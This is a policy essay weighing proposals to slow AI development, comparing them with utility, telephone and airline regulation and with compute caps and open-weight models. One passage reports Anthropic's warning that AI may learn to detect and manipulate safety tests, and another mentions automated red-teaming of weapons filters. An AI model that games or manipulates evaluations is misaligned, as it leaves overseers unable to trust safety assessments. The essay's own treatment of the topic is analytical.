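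Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. If all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen this cycle by 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with the older model, hire more people or buy more chips.

A cap on computing power would also weaken over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that, every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model. After two years at that rate, a developer could do with a given amount of computing power what takes eight times as much today. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent further progress.

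### Two licensed developers and their data centres

This thought experiment is the author's own, and its figures are invented. The government licenses two AI developers and bans all others. It sets their prices the way a state commission sets a utility's. The prices cover operating costs, depreciation and a 10 percent return on a rate base of data centres, although investors require only 8 percent.

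Demand grows, and one of the developers can meet it either by building $50 billion of data centres that last five years or by paying engineers $4 billion a year to reduce the computing power its models use.

| | Build data centres | Pay engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in the first year | $15 billion | $4 billion |
| Customers pay over five years | $65 billion | $20 billion |
| Return above what investors require, first year | $1 billion | $0 |
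| Return above what investors require, five years | $3 billion | $0 |

In the first year, customers pay $10 billion for the data centres' depreciation and a $5 billion return on them. The return then falls as the data centres lose value. The engineers cost far less, but the developer passes their wages on to customers without a margin, so it earns more by building data centres. Because data centres lose value much faster than power stations, the developer also has to keep buying new chips to keep earning a return.

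A regulator could refuse to pay for unnecessary data centres, but it would have trouble identifying them. It would have only two companies to compare, both with the same reason to build, and either could justify a new data centre by planning a larger training run. The government would then be paying for more of the computing power that a pacing agreement might limit.

The formula has one advantage for safety. The developer would keep earning a return on its data centres while it tested a finished model, so a delay would cost it less than it costs a company that depends on sales. Cutting the allowed return to 8 percent would remove the reward for building data centres, but the two developers could still race to build the better model.

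### Comparisons with telephones and railways

Goldstein and Salib reject utility regulation for AI altogether. They argue that training a model, though expensive, costs little compared with the revenue it can bring in. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and earns more than $10 billion. They say a railway would not have stayed a monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. They also doubt that the company with the most users will pull ahead by collecting the most data, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

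Their main objection to a regulated monopoly is that even experts disagree about which research will work, so they want many companies to make large bets, expecting most to fail. This is a strong argument against letting one utility and its regulator choose the direction of research, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks AI is already improving too fast.

Lawrence calls telephony a "highly imperfect analogy" for AI in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which he wrote for a 2024 symposium when he was policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. A telephone network only carries what people say, whereas a model produces its own answers. But both require a huge initial investment, and the United States still has three large competing mobile networks. Brookings concludes from the same history that equal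 access to telephone lines helped the early internet grow.

Lawrence also disputes that security requires a monopoly. The three mobile networks together answer thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies, under detailed laws about what the agencies may ask for. This shows that the government can work with several competing companies. It is weaker evidence that officials could supervise AI safety. Handing over call records is a routine task, while there is still no agreed way to establish that a model is safe.

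### Whether officials can measure safety

Telephone companies can count outages, and an engineer can measure the signal that a device puts on the line. Anthropic, by contrast, says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. One of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. Anthropic therefore asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed list of controls, but concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

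Anthropic also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The makers of telephone standards did not have this problem, because a telephone works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it.

Some safety work can be measured. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with the outsiders' from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. The test is clear, but it can't reveal weaknesses that both the system and the outsiders missed. Anthropic also graded itself, which Williams and Freund see as a general problem with its policy.

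Outside evaluators would help if they were independent of the companies they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article opposing his plan, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with that much to lose may hesitate to criticise its client. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also collects fees from the companies it regulates, but those companies can't replace it with a more lenient inspector.

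Catastrophes are too rare in both nuclear power and AI for regulators to judge safety by counting them. But nuclear regulators have decades of experience with how small failures become large ones, which AI regulators would lack.

### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

A traveller flying from Boston to Washington couldn't avoid the Board's fares by choosing a foreign airline. But an American business that wants a more capable model than American rules allow may be able to get one from abroad. Some developers also publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, no matter what its developer later agrees to.

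Goldstein and Salib estimate that such freely available models are about six months behind the most advanced ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The head of the Frontier Model Forum had earlier told Congress that the lead over foreign models was 4 to 6 months. These are rough estimates of slightly different things, but six months is consistent with all of them.

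Without foreign cooperation, a slowdown by American developers can postpone dangerous AI by about as long as their lead. If they had a six-month lead and stopped work while everyone else continued at the same speed, the lead would be gone in six months. If they worked at half speed, it would last a year, but they would still have delayed themselves by only six months. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks another year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a delay of at most a year.

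The lead could last longer than this calculation suggests. Foreign developers that rely on distillation would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Limits on chip exports could hold them back too, and Amodei wants to keep those limits.

Falling costs make competition in AI harder to limit. If training costs keep halving every eight months, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in two years, and many more developers will be able to afford it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has said that it trained a model much better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million, while OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the research behind its model, but other developers can now use that research. A telephone company could disconnect a faulty device, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

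Governments limited international airline routes by treaty. The two most important governments for AI, those of the United States and China, do not appear ready to do the same. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The two countries have since set up a useful hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a treaty to limit the pace of AI development would also need inspectors.

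### Whether protected developers would spend more on safety

Anthropic has increased its safety work without protection from competition. Nolan reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to work on security, monitoring and other safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Sharma reports that Jon Benton, who resigned from Anthropic, has said that AI companies are "underinvesting in safety". Both could be right, because Anthropic could move this many people and still have fewer than the work needs.

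Extra profit might not do much to change this. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading developers operate at a loss, probably because they invest heavily in research and growth. They might well spend any extra profit from limits on competition the same way. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which it has not done. The government could require such a minimum from every developer without limiting how many there are, although companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work.

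A pacing agreement would give developers time rather than money. They could use that time for safety research, or to prepare a larger training run for when the agreement ends.

### Revising the rules and ending them

Rules for AI may need to change much faster than airline or telephone rules did. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, examines a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In 2024, roughly the same models met each test. But analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so a model could soon exceed the computing threshold but cost too little to be covered. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing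 threshold, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold.

The note compares the bill with early safety laws for steamboats. Congress passed one in 1838 and had to legislate again in 1852 and 1871. An AI law with fixed thresholds could become outdated within a couple of years, so an expert agency would need the power to change them. Amodei's proposal partly provides for this, since a qualified agency could extend the waiting period.

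Companies can revise their own policies faster. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February. With quick revisions, a company can keep its policy up to date with the technology, but it can also drop an inconvenient promise.

Ending a regime is harder when established firms benefit from it. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, also worries that the leading developers would write the rules, and says Amodei's plan includes no check on the officials who enforce them. An expiry date would force Congress to vote before the limits could continue, but Congress might keep extending them, as it has repeatedly done with the liability cap for nuclear plants.

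A pacing agreement could also end badly if companies kept building data centres during the slowdown, because they could then start much larger training runs as soon as it stopped. The developers in the thought experiment would be especially likely to keep building, since they earn more for every data centre.

### When delay is the purpose

Critics of the Bell System fault it for holding back inventions. Lawrence reports that the number of telephone equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, as Bell lost its power to ban outside devices, and that customers later got new devices such as the fax machine.

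We can't use the estimated 19 percent rise in telecommunications patents after the 1984 breakup to estimate the harm a pacing agreement would do. An agreement that reduced AI patents by 19 percent might prevent both a new medicine and a better way to attack computer systems, and preventing the second would be part of its purpose. But an AI regime that fixed prices or guaranteed returns could still waste money much as the airline and electricity regimes did, and that waste would not improve safety.

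The benefits forgone still count. Amodei himself entered the field hoping that AI would help find treatments for major diseases, and a treatment that arrives six months late is too late for some patients. A delay is worth its cost if

Δp × H > b × t

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, H is the harm it would do, b is the yearly benefit that better models would bring and t is the length of the delay in years. Suppose better models would bring benefits of $300 billion a year, and a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm. A six-month delay then costs $150 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. If developers spent the six months waiting instead of improving their safeguards, the delay probably wouldn't achieve that.

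The yearly benefit in this calculation includes only what better models would add, because people could keep using the models they already have. A waiting period on using new models to build stronger ones would sacrifice even less of that benefit than a general slowdown, since a hospital or laboratory could use a new model for its own work in the meantime.
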